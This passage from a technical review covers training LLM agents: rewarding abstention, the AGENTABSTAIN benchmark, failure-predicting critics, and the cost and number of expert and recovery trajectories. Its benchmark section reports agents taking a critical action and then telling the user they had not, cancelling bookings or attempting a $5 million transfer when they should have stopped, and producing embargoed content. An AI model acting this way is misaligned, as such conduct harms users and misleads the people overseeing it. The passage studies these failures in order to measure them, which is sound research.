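Suppose that eight attempts produce one correct answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions. The ordinary advantage of abstaining is +0.71, and the adjustment raises it to +1.37. With five correct answers and one wrong one, the adjustment lowers it from −0.71 to −1.37. The adjustment thus increases the credit for abstaining when an attempt would probably have failed, and the penalty when it would probably have succeeded. However, the estimate of whether an attempt would have succeeded comes from the other attempts,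 and nobody continues the abandoned run to check it.

Pan and colleagues adjust the advantage instead of the reward because a higher reward for abstaining would raise the group's average and so weaken the credit for a rare correct answer. When they tried adjusting the reward, accuracy fell by 0.76 points.

The ordinary scheme already encourages the same behavior, which may explain why the measured benefit is small. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the adjusted method beat the ordinary one on 17 of 31 datasets, close to what chance would produce, and the researchers trained each model only once. The tests also used single questions, where abstaining has no side effects and leaves no half-finished work to clean up.

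Rewarding abstention can make training collapse. Early in training, an agent that fails most of its attempts gets more reward by abstaining. Once every attempt in a group abstains, the rewards are all equal and the agent gets no training signal to try again. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned to abstain on the entire training set under an ordinary policy-gradient method. In the same setting, the paper's method, GracefulRL, reached a 21% success rate and abstained 58% of the time.

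As a fix, *Abstention as an Action* favours continuing to reward correct answers while training the agent's stated confidence with a Brier score, which is close to Hathidara's approach. A separate rule can then determine when the agent stops, so a user can change the threshold for a more dangerous task without retraining the agent.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains search agents, whose work is closer to long tasks. It sets the reward for abstaining on each question based on the agent's estimated chance of answering correctly. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and abstaining earns roughly 1 minus the estimated chance. A further penalty adjusts the reward if the agent starts abstaining too often or too rarely.

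Recovery training can easily leave out abstention, which means stopping when a task can't be completed. *Bench2Robust* (2026) trains tool-using agents to recover from failures and includes some impossible tasks, but its reward has no positive term for stopping correctly. An unfinished run earns partial credit for matching the required actions. The paper therefore treats the impossible tasks only as exposure, and doesn't claim that the reward taught the agent to abstain.

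### Agents that act when they should stop

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pairs each task that an agent should carry out with a nearly identical one where it should refuse or ask a question. The two versions differ by a single change to the request, the tools or the environment. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly. This prevents an agent that always refuses from getting a perfect score, as it would on a benchmark of impossible tasks alone.

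The benchmark has 263 pairs in 42 simulated environments, all generated automatically. Three annotators each judged 94–98% of 100 sampled pairs to be well designed. For tasks that change something, a program checks whether the agent took the critical action, and a language model judges whether it refused or asked. In one pair, a file's metadata lists its version as 2024, but the official registry lists 2025, so the agent shouldn't write a briefing that treats the file as the approved version.

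Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models, at 59.5% of pairs, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. Developers have released stronger models since. On average, agents handled 80.6% of the tasks where they should act but only 59.1% of those where they should stop. Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better on the tasks where it should stop. Gemini 3 Flash had the widest gap, at 91.7% when it should act and 43.6% when it should stop.

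Agents did worst on problems with conflicting evidence, getting an average of 28% of pairs correct, and best on problems where a necessary tool was missing, at 67%. Similarly, agents recover more easily from explicit failures than from plausible but wrong information.

Agents were no more cautious when their actions had consequences. The judge classed 63% of responses as refusals on tasks that change the environment, and 62% on tasks that only ask for information. Given contradictory instructions for rebooking a flight, seven models cancelled the existing reservation before pointing out the problem. In 115 runs, or 2.6% of those that called for stopping, the agent took the critical action and then told the user it had not. Three models tried to transfer $5 million, which failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money.

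Among failures where the reason to stop appeared during the run, 74% came after the agent had received the decisive information from a tool, so more searching wouldn't have helped. Some agents mentioned the problem and went ahead anyway. GPT-5.4, for example, read out a label marking material as confidential and embargoed, then produced the protected content. A better confidence estimate will prevent such failures only if it also changes what the agent does next.

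### Does better confidence lead to better recovery?

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, tested whether predicting failure helps an agent avoid it. They trained a small critic model, based on Qwen3-0.6B, to predict at each step whether a run would fail. Its AUROC was 0.94 on unseen tasks from HotpotQA and GAIA, the two benchmarks used in its training. When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 60%, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it retry, or added a warning to the history. It could intervene up to three times per run.

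The researchers ran each version with the critic's original probabilities and again after calibrating them. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Benchmark and agent | No critic | Undo, original | Undo, calibrated | Warning, original | Warning, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-8B | 57.0 | 53.3 | 54.7 | 51.3 | 49.7 |
| HotpotQA, GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 70.3 | 68.7 | 67.3 | 66.7 |
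| HotpotQA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 38.0 | 38.5 | 34.7 | 36.7 |
| GAIA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 12.2 | 14.4 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B | 5.8 | 7.9 | 6.9 | 8.6 | 7.8 |

Interrupting the agent never improved results on HotpotQA or GAIA, and it severely hurt MiniMax-M2.1's performance. Calibrating the critic made no consistent difference to the results, although it cut the critic's expected calibration error for Qwen3-8B from 0.245 to 0.136. The calibration method changes how often the critic's risk estimate crosses the 60% threshold, but not how the critic ranks runs by risk.

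The explanation is that an interruption can rescue a failing run or ruin a good one. Let $f$ be the failure rate without a critic, $r$ the share of failures that intervention rescues, and $d$ the share of successes that it ruins. The change in the success rate is

$$f\,r - (1-f)\,d$$

which is positive only if $f > d/(r+d)$. In a trial of 50 ALFWorld tasks, intervention rescued about 12% of Qwen3-8B's failures and ruined about 56% of its successes, so it could help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. The agent failed 89% of the time, and its success rate did rise. On HotpotQA, nearly all the damage came from interruptions in the first two steps, where agents often abandoned an answer that was already right.

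Better prediction could keep the critic from ruining runs that would have succeeded, but it would not make failing runs easier to repair. Vasudev and colleagues calculated that if the critic interrupted only runs that would otherwise fail, success on HotpotQA would rise by 4.0 to 7.7 points, depending on the agent. Running each task twice and always picking the better result would add 6.7 to 11 points. That is also an ideal case, and it works only if attempts have no lasting effects.

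These limits apply to agents that had no recovery training and received little more than an undo or a brief warning. A higher $r$ would make the same critic more useful. The CUA-Recovery finding that agents seldom repair the errors they notice suggests the same bottleneck. Hathidara's results also fit, because better confidence estimates did not change task completion in ALFWorld. Completion in TextWorld rose from 14.6% to 26.2%, but training there also rewarded success directly.

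None of these experiments trains an agent both to recover from errors and to estimate its chance of success. A direct test would start with two copies of an agent trained on recoveries, such as ReRail-35B-A3B. One copy would learn to state its chance of success and would check its earlier work when its confidence was low, while the other would make the same number of checks at random points. Comparing the two on the same failed runs would show whether confidence helps the agent repair errors. Vasudev and colleagues' critic did only slightly better than random interruptions at the same rate, with 51% of HotpotQA tasks completed against 49%.

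It is also unclear whether a student's confidence stays calibrated when it learns from a stronger teacher. The student may copy the teacher's confident tone without matching its success rate, and it will reach states that the teacher would have avoided. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* found no study that measured calibration on a distilled student's own runs. Recovery training could instead make confidence estimates too low, because a predictor fitted before that training would still treat a visible mistake as a sign of failure after the agent had learned to fix it.

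## What an expert trajectory costs

Almost every method so far needs good runs, which cost from under a dollar to several hundred dollars each, depending on who produces them, how long they are and how many attempts fail. The total cost also depends on how many runs an agent needs and how much use researchers can make of the failed ones.

### Cost per kept trajectory

Each run that passes the checks has to cover the cost of the runs that don't. Let $a$ be the cost of one attempt, $v$ the cost of checking it, and $y$ the yield, the share of attempts that pass. Each kept trajectory then costs

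$$C = \frac{a+v}{y}$$

Hu and colleagues estimate that one desktop run by GPT 5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 costs $1.41. At that price, if a program checks the results for free, each kept trajectory costs $2.82 when 50% of runs pass and $14.10 when 10% pass. A judge that costs 40 cents per run, roughly what GPT 5.5 cost Lù and colleagues, raises those figures to $3.62 and $18.10. Stopping at the first success does not change the average cost, because at a 10% success rate it still takes ten attempts on average to get one success.

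The formula counts every run that passes the check, including wrong ones, so it understates the cost of a correct run when the judge is lenient. In the earlier example, the judge accepted 235 of a weak agent's 1,000 runs, but only 45 of those were correct. At $1.81 for each attempt and its check, an accepted run costs $7.70, while a correct one costs about $40.

Cheap judges have a similar problem. In Lù and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 mini cost 11 cents per run, but its balanced accuracy on the hard cases was only 69.2%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite cost 9 cents and scored 52.1%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

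### People recording their own work

AgentNet, the set of human demonstrations described earlier, is at the cheap end. *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that annotating about 22,000 desktop tasks cost around $20,000, or about 91 cents per task. The annotators completed roughly ten tasks an hour, which implies pay of about $9 an hour. They worked part-time over six months.

The tasks were short, averaging 18.6 steps, and the recording method saved time. Annotators used their own computers while a program recorded the screen, mouse and keyboard in the background. They chose their own tasks, using a list of about 200 applications and websites. They were allowed to make mistakes, whereas earlier projects had required flawless runs. A model later marked the wrong and redundant steps so that training could skip them. After verification, the final dataset contained 22,625 of the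 24,095 uploaded tasks, or about 94%.

The human recordings alone made poor training data. When a model was fine-tuned only on the screenshots and actions, it completed 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld. Wang and colleagues therefore had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write the missing reasoning. For each step, it compared the screenshots before and after the action, judged whether the action was right, and wrote the thoughts that would lead to it. This added about 60 cents per task, bringing the total to roughly $32,000, or $1.45 per task.

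Each of AgentHorizon's 850 recordings took 4 hours to make, followed by 1.7 hours for a first review, 1.2 hours for a second and 15 minutes to check the type of mistake. The recordings total only 166 hours, or about 12 minutes each. Much of the rest of the 4 hours presumably went into designing the paired tasks.

Lù and colleagues don't give a wage, so the table uses three. The lowest is the rate implied by AgentNet's figures, $25 is a plausible rate for a graduate student, and $100 is an assumed rate for a specialist. The last row divides all the hours by the 523 recordings confirmed as successes in review.

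| Trajectory | Human time | Cost at $9 an hour | Cost at $25 an hour | Cost at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentNet, about 19 steps | 6 minutes | $0.90 | $2.50 | $10 |
| AgentHorizon, about 121 steps, recording only | 4 hours | $36 | $100 | $400 |
| AgentHorizon, with reviews | 7.15 hours | $64 | $179 | $715 |
| AgentHorizon, per confirmed success | 11.6 hours | $105 | $291 | $1,162 |

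The AgentHorizon runs are about six and a half times as long as AgentNet's but took 40 times as long to make. The last row makes AgentHorizon look worse than it should, because AgentHorizon also uses its recordings as examples of failure. But anyone buying long demonstrations for imitation would have to pay for the ones that reviewers reject.

Cheap labour can also affect what the student learns. Wang and colleagues point out that annotators may not know the most efficient way to do a task, such as using a keyboard shortcut or a short script. They estimate that only 12.9% of AgentNet's tasks need professional knowledge.

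### Who does the recording

Wang and colleagues hired 634 people, including their own students, students at other universities, and workers from four annotation companies and the crowd-work platform Prolific. Prolific supplied 294 people, nearly half the total, but they produced only 5% of the uploads, about four each. The four companies supplied 167 people, who produced 53% of the uploads. One company's 30 workers uploaded 5,000 tasks, an average of 167 each. Most of the data thus came from people who did the job repeatedly, which would help them get faster.

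AgentHorizon's annotators came from Turing, a data vendor, which also supplied the hours in the table. Vendors have an interest in such figures because hours can justify a price. The project took 6,077.5 hours, against an original estimate of 1,960. Lù and colleagues attribute the overrun to additional rounds of review during calibration, but that can't be the whole explanation, because recording alone took 3,400 hours, more than the estimate for the entire project.

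Recording work on real computers also requires checking for private information. AgentNet's annotators signed consent forms and could inspect everything before uploading it. The team then reviewed each task, with GPT-4o as a second check, and rejected any that contained private information. GPT-4o was fast but overcautious, and sometimes flagged a recording as highly sensitive because a password box was on screen, even if nobody had typed in it.

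### Trajectories generated by models

Models can produce runs without annotators. *AgentSynth* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a cost of 60 cents per desktop run. It compares this with three methods for generating web runs: AgentTrek at 55 cents, Explorer at 28 cents and InSTA at 27 cents.

AgentSynth builds a long task out of short ones:

1. A model looks at the desktop and proposes a simple task suited to a randomly chosen persona.
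2. GPT-4.1 plans each action, and a second model turns the plan into exact clicks and keystrokes, for at most ten steps.
3. A cheaper model checks the result. If the agent finished only part of the task, another model rewrites the task description to match what the agent did.
4. A model proposes a follow-up task that starts from the current state, and the process repeats.
5. After six short tasks, a model summarises them as a single long one.

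Each step in AgentSynth costs about 1.1 cents, mostly for reading screenshots, and a typical run has 50 steps. AgentTrek costs about 4.5 cents per step, and its runs average 12 steps. AgentNet's recordings cost about 8 cents per step, including the reasoning.

The 60 cents is the cost of one attempt, whether or not it succeeds. Xie and colleagues report that 52% of their attempts to generate the longest tasks succeeded. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each successful run costs about $1.15.

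Their comparison used a simpler method, in which a model wrote a whole task in one go and an agent then attempted it. The yield fell from 64% for tasks of 5 to 10 actions to 11% for tasks of 20 to 30. At 1.1 cents per step, the cost of a kept run rises from about 13 cents to $2.50. The longer runs have a little over three times as many steps but cost about 19 times as much, because longer attempts cost more and fail more often.

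Building the run from short pieces avoids most of that drop in yield, but it makes the data less useful for learning recovery. The checker reviews the work at least every ten steps, and a partly failed piece gets a new description that makes it count as a success. An agent trained on such runs would therefore rarely see a mistake that stays hidden for long.

Xie and colleagues also call their method orders of magnitude cheaper than human annotation. They base this on benchmarks that took 2 to 17 hours per task, or $4 to $425 at assumed wages of $2 to $25 an hour. But those hours were spent creating benchmark tasks rather than recording runs. AgentNet's 91 cents is a better comparison for short tasks, and is about the price of a model-generated run. The human price rises much faster for long and specialised work, where models also fail most often.

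The automatic checker accepts some bad runs. When people checked a random sample of 100 runs, they agreed with its verdict in 88% of cases. In a separate test, Xie and colleagues altered runs to miss the goal narrowly, for example by saving a file under an almost correct name, and the checker accepted 12% of these runs.

### When the teacher's tokens are the small part

The fee for using the teacher model is sometimes a minor expense. In *ML-Agent*, Liu, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter agent to improve machine-learning programs, using 10,000 runs by GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive model. In each run, the teacher repeatedly edits a program, trains a model with it and checks the score. The researchers capped runs at 15 steps and 30 minutes, which still allows up to 5,000 hours of running time. To keep this manageable, they used only nine tasks, chosen partly because they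 ran quickly.

The same expense affected how Liu and colleagues did reinforcement learning. They took 10,000 states from the teacher's runs and had the student choose one action in each, rather than carry out whole runs. This saves time but gives the student little practice in dealing with its own mistakes.

The return on this spending comes when the agent is in use. The finished agent cost less than a cent per run, while agents based on large models such as GPT-5 cost more than 20 times as much for similar or worse results. If a trained agent saved 20 cents per run, for instance, a $5,000 training set would pay for itself after 25,000 runs.

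Checking is the recurring expense in *MemBuilder*, in which Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to keep notes on long conversations. Claude 4.5 Sonnet first worked through 50 dialogues, with about 2,400 sessions in total, and updated four kinds of notes after each session. This produced about 9,600 examples, which mainly taught the smaller model to write notes in a valid format.

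Reinforcement learning used another 50 dialogues. A strong model wrote questions about each session in advance. During training, the student wrote $N$ sets of notes for a session, a capable model answered the $J$ questions from each set, and a judge marked the answers. One session therefore needs about $2NJ$ calls to other models. Eight sets of notes and five questions would mean 80 calls, and the student would need new ones every time it practised on that session, whereas a demonstration can be reused for free once someone has paid for it.

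### The bill for CUA-Recovery

Hu and colleagues published an unusually detailed account of what they spent on CUA-Recovery, though several figures are estimates. The table groups their spending on commercial models.

| Purpose | Cost (US dollars) |
|---|---|
| Judging evaluation runs | 8,640 |
| Running commercial agents from a clean start | 2,316 |
| Running commercial agents from failed states | 533 |
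| Building the tasks and writing instructions | 284 |
| 3,350 recovery attempts by the teacher, at $1.41 each | 4,720 |
| Total | 16,493 |

Only the last two items went into building the data. Together they come to about $5,000, or 58 cents for each of the 8,577 recoveries, slightly less than AgentSynth's 60 cents. More than half of the total went to judging.

The estimate of $1.41 per teacher attempt may be too low. Hu and colleagues took it from runs that start from scratch on ordinary MyPCBench tasks, where one pass through all 184 tasks cost $260. Recovery runs start with a long history and may need many more steps. For Claude Opus 4.8, the team estimated 38 minutes for a run from scratch and 70 minutes for one that takes over a failed task.

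A much larger expense, the base model's failed attempts, is missing. The base model failed 24 times before each of the teacher's attempts, or about 80,400 times in all. These failed attempts incurred no fees because the team ran the model on its own hardware, but the list of GPU time, which totals 9,322 hours, doesn't include them either.

Their size can be estimated from the evaluation, where the base model used eight GPUs for about 10 minutes per run, or 1.35 GPU-hours. At that rate, 80,400 runs would take about 108,000 GPU-hours, more than eleven times the listed total. At $2 per GPU-hour, they would cost $216,000, or $25 per recovery.

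The true cost is probably well below $25 per recovery, because the estimate gives each run eight GPUs to itself. A server that handled many runs at once would need far fewer GPU-hours per run. But even a tenth of the estimate would add $2.50 to each recovery, and the teacher's fee would be a small part of the total.

The bill also omits the runs that produced the failures. Its clean-start runs are attempts at MyPCBench's 184 original tasks, while the failures came from running six agents on 477 longer workflows. One attempt per agent at each workflow would be 2,862 runs. The three commercial agents would account for half of these runs, which would cost about $2,000 at the clean-start price. The real cost would probably be higher, since a typical workflow takes 85 to 150 steps, compared with 20 to 45 for an original task.

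Human labour adds to the cost. Ten graduate students labelled the failed runs for the test set. Each earned $100 per group of runs, so each group cost $1,000 to label. The training set used automatic labels instead.

Fine-tuning took 1,152 GPU-hours (64 GPUs for 18 hours), about an eighth of the listed total. Nearly all the rest went to evaluation.

### Why recoveries cost more than clean demonstrations

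A clean demonstration needs one successful run, while a recovery demonstration needs a failed run, the location of the mistake, a way to return to that state, and a successful repair. Each stage costs money and eliminates some of the candidate examples.

The failures have to come from suitable tasks. Hu and colleagues had a model convert MyPCBench's tasks into an executable form so that a program could check their workflows. The conversion took 483 calls at 46 cents each, and 135 of the 184 tasks passed the checks. Most of the rest failed because the model's version didn't fit the actual databases.

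The verifiers also needed testing, since one that accepts wrong results would let bad repairs into the training set. The team corrupted intermediate values, for example by shifting a date or leaving out a fee, and reran the workflows 17,857 times. They kept a workflow only if the verifiers caught at least half of its corruptions, and 327 of 417 candidates passed. Only three would have passed with the original verifiers, which mostly tested whether a run's results were consistent with one another.

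This was practical because the runs were scripted and involved no agent. The team also cut the time per run from 8.9 seconds to 0.1 by recomputing only the databases that had changed. All 17,857 runs would then take about half an hour instead of 44 hours.

The pipeline also discards a failed run if it can't locate and classify the mistake, or can't repair unrelated earlier ones. It discards any replayed state that differs from the recorded one. Replaying needs no model calls, but it works only in an environment that behaves the same way every time, so it would be much harder on a live website. The team switched off automatic updates and notifications for this reason.

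These stages can be added to the cost formula. Suppose that an ordinary run costs $c$, a share $f$ of runs gives a usable failure, each failure provides $k$ starting points, and researchers eventually obtain a repair from a share $s$ of those points. Each recovery then costs

$$C_{\text{recovery}} = \frac{c}{f\,k\,s} + \frac{a+v}{y}$$

The first term pays for the failures and the second for the attempts to repair them.

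For example, suppose that every run, including a repair attempt, costs $1.41, and half of the runs give usable failures. Suppose also that each failure has about 3.6 starting points, as in CUA-Recovery's test set, and that 70% of them lead to a repair. Producing the failures then costs $1.12 per recovery. If one repair attempt in ten succeeds and checking is free, the attempts cost another $14.10, for a total of about $15. A clean demonstration costs $2.82 if half of the runs give a usable one.

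Most of the difference arises because few attempted repairs succeed, so a hint that doubles the success rate saves far more than a cheaper way of producing failures. This changes if people have to find the mistakes. Finding an error in a run of 120 steps could easily take an hour, and an hour of work per failure at $25 would add about $10 to each recovery.

Recording the mistakes that human demonstrators make and correct costs almost nothing extra, since AgentNet's annotators produced theirs during ordinary recording. But these mistakes are mostly slips in execution, so the cheapest corrections are a poor match for the errors agents make.

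### Limits on using a teacher's output

Some training data is off limits regardless of budget, because providers including OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' outputs to develop competing models. These restrictions are contractual, so they bind customers even if copying the outputs would otherwise be legal. It is less clear whether a narrow agent or a research model counts as competing than whether a general chatbot does.

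The restriction can matter even when people record the demonstrations. AgentNet's actions came from human annotators, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the reasoning, and the recordings were of little use without that reasoning. A company that wants to sell an agent trained on such data would need to check the terms that apply to both the actions and the reasoning.

One way around the problem is to use a teacher with downloadable weights and a licence that allows training on its outputs, such as Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct, which Li and colleagues used in their alternating-turns experiments. Another is to have the student write its own repairs with hints, as in most of CUA-Recovery's training set. Both replace fees with GPU time. A weaker teacher usually has a lower yield, so a free model can cost more per kept trajectory than a commercial one.

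## How many trajectories are needed

The cost of a training set depends on the number of runs and the price of each, and published sets vary widely in size. ReTerm used 6,000 recoveries for fine-tuning, and CUA-Recovery's training set has 8,577, but some researchers report large gains from fewer than 100 runs. Such small sets seem to work mainly when the base model is already capable and the training runs closely resemble the test.

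### The case for 78 runs

*LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a few well-chosen demonstrations are enough to train an agent. Developers and researchers supplied 60 of its 78 requests from their own work, and GPT-5 wrote the other 18 from GitHub pull requests. Four PhD students worked through the requests with GPT-5 as the agent, giving it feedback and repeating each task until it succeeded. The resulting trajectories average about 42,400 tokens each, or about 3.3 million in total.

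The researchers fine-tuned GLM-4.5, an open model with 355 billion parameters, on these runs. Its average score on AgencyBench, a set of ten multi-part programming and research tasks, rose from 45.1% to 73.5%. Training the same model on 10,000 programming runs from another group's dataset raised its score to only 47.8%.

That comparison varies much more than the number of runs. Xiao and colleagues collected their runs in SII CLI, the command-line harness they also used for the test, and chose requests from the same two kinds of work. Training on two other datasets, with 260 and 7,610 runs, made the model worse at AgencyBench, so the harm from a poor match can outweigh the benefit of more data. The training requests may also be very close to the test tasks. The paper's example request is for a Gomoku game built in five stages, and one of the ten AgencyBench tasks is also to build a Gomoku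 game.

The gains elsewhere were small. Across seven scores on general tests of coding and tool use, the model's average rose from 48.7% to 50.0% without the harness and from 42.1% to 45.6% with it. (The paper's higher averages include AgencyBench.) The model did worse with the harness than without it both before and after training, and part of what it learned from the 78 runs may have been how to work in SII CLI.

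### 312 human runs and 27,000 decisions

*Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (He, Jin and Liu, 2025) started with 312 short tasks that two people recorded on Windows computers in a single day. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the thoughts behind each human action. At every step, it also received the task, the screenshot and the human's earlier actions, and proposed nine alternative actions, which were not executed. The student model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, learned from all ten actions at each step, so the 312 runs became about 27,000 training examples.

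The finished agent, PC Agent-E, completed more tasks than Claude on WindowsAgentArena-V2, a benchmark of 141 tasks:

| Training data | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.9 |
| 312 human runs with Claude's thoughts | 17.2 |
| 3,120 complete runs by Claude | 26.2 |
| 312 human runs and 2,808 complete runs by Claude | 26.9 |
| 312 human runs with Claude's thoughts and alternative actions | 36.0 |
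| Claude 3.7 Sonnet itself | 32.6 |

The human runs added 2.3 points, or about three tasks, even with Claude's thoughts included. Claude's alternative actions added another 18.8 points. The figure of 312 therefore measures only the human work, while most of the improvement came from Claude.

The human runs were still useful because they gave Claude good states from which to propose actions. When Claude did the same tasks from start to finish, ten times each, its runs made a weaker training set. He et al. attribute this to errors that accumulated over Claude's runs. They trained on all 3,120 runs, so removing the failures might have given a better result. Collecting the complete runs also took about 900 hours, compared with three hours for the proposed actions.

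Because the alternatives never ran, the history in every example contains only the human's actions, from which the researchers had removed errors. The student therefore gets no practice in states created by its own mistakes. Even so, the researchers saw more checking and self-correction when they read 50 runs in which PC Agent-E succeeded and the base model had failed. Raising the limit from 30 steps to 50 lowered PC Agent-E's success rate from 36.0% to 31.4%, mainly because it kept working after finishing and sometimes undid the result. More than 90% of the human runs had 15 steps or fewer.

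### How much the base model could already do

A few dozen runs can show a model how to organise a task and which tools to call, but they can't contain much new knowledge. If the runs mostly bring out abilities the model already has, a more capable model should benefit more from the same data.

The results partly fit this. PC Agent-E's training data raised the 72-billion-parameter model by 21.1 points, but a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family improved only from 5.0% to 6.4%, a gain of two tasks. He et al. found that training had mainly improved planning. The smaller model still lacked knowledge of the software and often clicked in the wrong place. LIMI's 78 runs raised GLM-4.5 by 28.4 points and the smaller GLM-4.5-Air by 17.3, but the smaller model had the larger relative gain, as its score doubled from 17.0% to 34.3%.

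A better test would have the base model attempt each task many times before training. If it solved a task in one of 50 attempts, the new runs probably made an existing ability more reliable, but if it never solved the task, the runs may have taught it something new.

### A learning curve for one kind of task

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From History to State*, trained Qwen3-8B to shop in WebShop using different numbers of expert runs, then tested it on 100 goals. It completed 16% of the goals after training on 25 runs and 57% after training on 1,000. Using all 1,571 available runs made little further difference.

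The untrained model completed 22.5% of the benchmark's full set of 500 goals, so training on the first 25 runs apparently didn't help at all. The small number of examples may not be the only reason. Each run contains about ten decisions, and the researchers kept the training settings fixed, so 25 runs gave only about 45 updates to the model's weights, compared with about 1,800 for 1,000 runs. More passes over the 25 runs might have raised the score.

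After SFT on every available run, the agent completed 62.2% of the 500 goals. Reinforcement learning raised that to 76.8%, so the flattening at the upper end is a limit of imitation rather than of the model. The test of 100 goals is too small to show exactly where the curve flattens, since a score of 57% has a standard error of about five points.

The figure of about 1,000 runs can't be assumed to hold for all agents, because every WebShop task follows the same procedure of searching for a product, opening its page, choosing options and buying it. Xie and colleagues also wrote a program that tracks progress and lists for the model the options it still has to select. An office agent has to learn many procedures and track its own progress. If learning one procedure didn't help with any other, 50 procedures at 1,000 runs each would require 50,000 runs.

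Related tasks share some skills, which lowers that total. In ALFWorld, Xie and colleagues compared using a separate set of added weights for each of five kinds of household task with using one set for all five. After SFT, the agent completed 70.9% of unfamiliar tasks with the shared set and 61.7% with the separate sets. But weights trained for one procedure didn't work on new procedures without further training.

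Song, Xiong and colleagues (2024) provide some older evidence about varied tasks in *AgentBank*. They collected 51,287 trajectories on 16 kinds of task and tested models on five other tasks. The table compares three agents built on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Training set | Runs | Kinds of task | Average score on unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentInstruct | 1,866 | 6 | 21.9 |
| Agent-FLAN | 24,703 | 7 | 23.7 |
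| AgentBank | 51,287 | 16 | 29.5 |

Scores rose by only 1.8 points with thirteen times as many runs on a similar number of tasks, but by 5.8 points when both the number of runs and the kinds of task doubled. This suggests that the variety of tasks matters more than the number of runs. But the datasets also differ in quality and in the other text the researchers mixed in, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

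### Why keeping only successes favours easy tasks

The number of runs can also be misleading because the usual filter changes which tasks remain. Suppose that a teacher attempts every task equally often, completes task $i$ with probability $p_i$, and researchers keep every success. The expected share of the training set that comes from task $i$ is then

$$\frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j}$$

Keeping only successful runs favors easy tasks, which Song and colleagues call difficulty bias. If half the tasks have a 90% success rate and the other half have a 10% rate, nine-tenths of the kept runs come from the easy half. The bias can be severe, since GPT-4 failed in more than 90% of the runs collected for AgentInstruct and those runs were discarded.

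Letting the teacher attempt each task several times and keeping at most one success per task reduces the bias toward easy tasks. With five attempts, the teacher completes a hard task at least once 41% of the time and an easy one almost always, so hard tasks make up 29% of the set instead of 10%. The hard tasks it never completes still have no example.

Song and colleagues used a method they call answer forcing on some of these. They showed GPT-4 its failed run along with the right answer, asked for a new run, and executed its actions to check them. Like the hints in ReRail, this produces examples of harder tasks, but the teacher may take a step that makes sense only to someone who already knows the answer.

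Difficulty bias matters especially for recovery, because hard tasks often require an agent to change course. Lan, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning*, saw this in WebShop. GPT-4 succeeded on only about 35% of their training tasks. After several rounds of training on successes, their student still hadn't solved about half of the tasks that GPT-4 had failed. On many of these, it bought something unsuitable from the first page of results instead of looking at the next page or going back to search again. The teacher's failed runs often contained the moves the student missed. In one, GPT-3.5 opened a table lamp instead of the requested wall lamp, noticed the problem and went back. The student could complete that task from the beginning but not from the page with the wrong lamp.

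### Useful actions in an expert's failed runs

The method that Lan and colleagues developed, Exploring Expert Failures (EEF), uses the student to find out which parts of an expert's run are worth copying:

1. The researchers fine-tune the student on the expert's successful runs.
2. The student attempts every training task from the beginning. It also starts from five evenly spaced points in each of the expert's runs, including the failures.
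3. If the student fails from the beginning but succeeds from a later point, the expert's actions up to that point become a training example, followed by the student's successful continuation. When several points work, the method chooses the one that needs the fewest expert actions.
4. If the student succeeds from one point but fails from the next, the method assumes that the expert did something harmful in between. It then looks for a successful run that passes through the bad state and trains the student only on the actions after that state.
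5. The researchers fine-tune the student on the selected examples and repeat from step 2.

For example, a failed run of 24 steps might have starting points after steps 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20. Suppose the student fails when it starts from the beginning, succeeds when it starts after step 4, fails after step 8 and succeeds again after step 12. Steps 1 to 4 become part of a solution to the task. Steps 9 to 12 become a recovery, because they take the run from a state where the student fails to one where it succeeds. The method doesn't train on steps 5 to 8.

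The student makes only one attempt from each point in a round, so luck affects these labels. If its chance of success is 50% from each of two neighbouring points, it will succeed from the first and fail from the second a quarter of the time, even if the expert did nothing wrong between them. The method also requires an environment that can restart from any saved state.

The student was Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table shows the percentage of test tasks completed, with columns for different collections of expert runs. "Attempts" is the number of times the student tried each task in each of three rounds.

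| Training method | 2,835 WebShop runs | 11,338 WebShop runs | 2,120 SciWorld runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the expert's successes | 39.6 | 46.4 | 61.0 |
| Rejection sampling, 1 attempt | 38.8 | 52.0 | 61.5 |
| Rejection sampling, 6 attempts | 41.4 | 53.6 | 62.5 |
| EEF, 6 attempts | 46.8 | 58.4 | 68.5 |
| EEF with added GPT-3.5 runs, 11 attempts | 50.0 | 62.0 | Not tested |

On the smaller WebShop collection, EEF matched SFT trained on the successes from a collection four times as large. It used more computation on the student's attempts to do this, which is worthwhile if expert runs are expensive. Runs from GPT-3.5, which cost a thirtieth as much as GPT-4's, also helped, even though GPT-3.5 completed only 23.2% of the test tasks.

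Returns fell quickly for rejection sampling, and going from one attempt to six added 1.0 to 2.6 points. In a separate test with a single round of training, rejection sampling stayed below 40% on the smaller WebShop collection even with 11 attempts per task. EEF reached 40% with two and was still improving with five starting points per expert run, the most that Lan and colleagues tried.

### Giving a failed run a new goal

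A run that fails at one task may be a good example of another. Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, describes an agent that compares seven suppliers and finds one just above the user's price limit. With a slightly higher limit in the request, the same run would be a success. AgentHER makes such changes automatically:

1. A classifier identifies the type of failure and discards runs with severe errors or no useful results.
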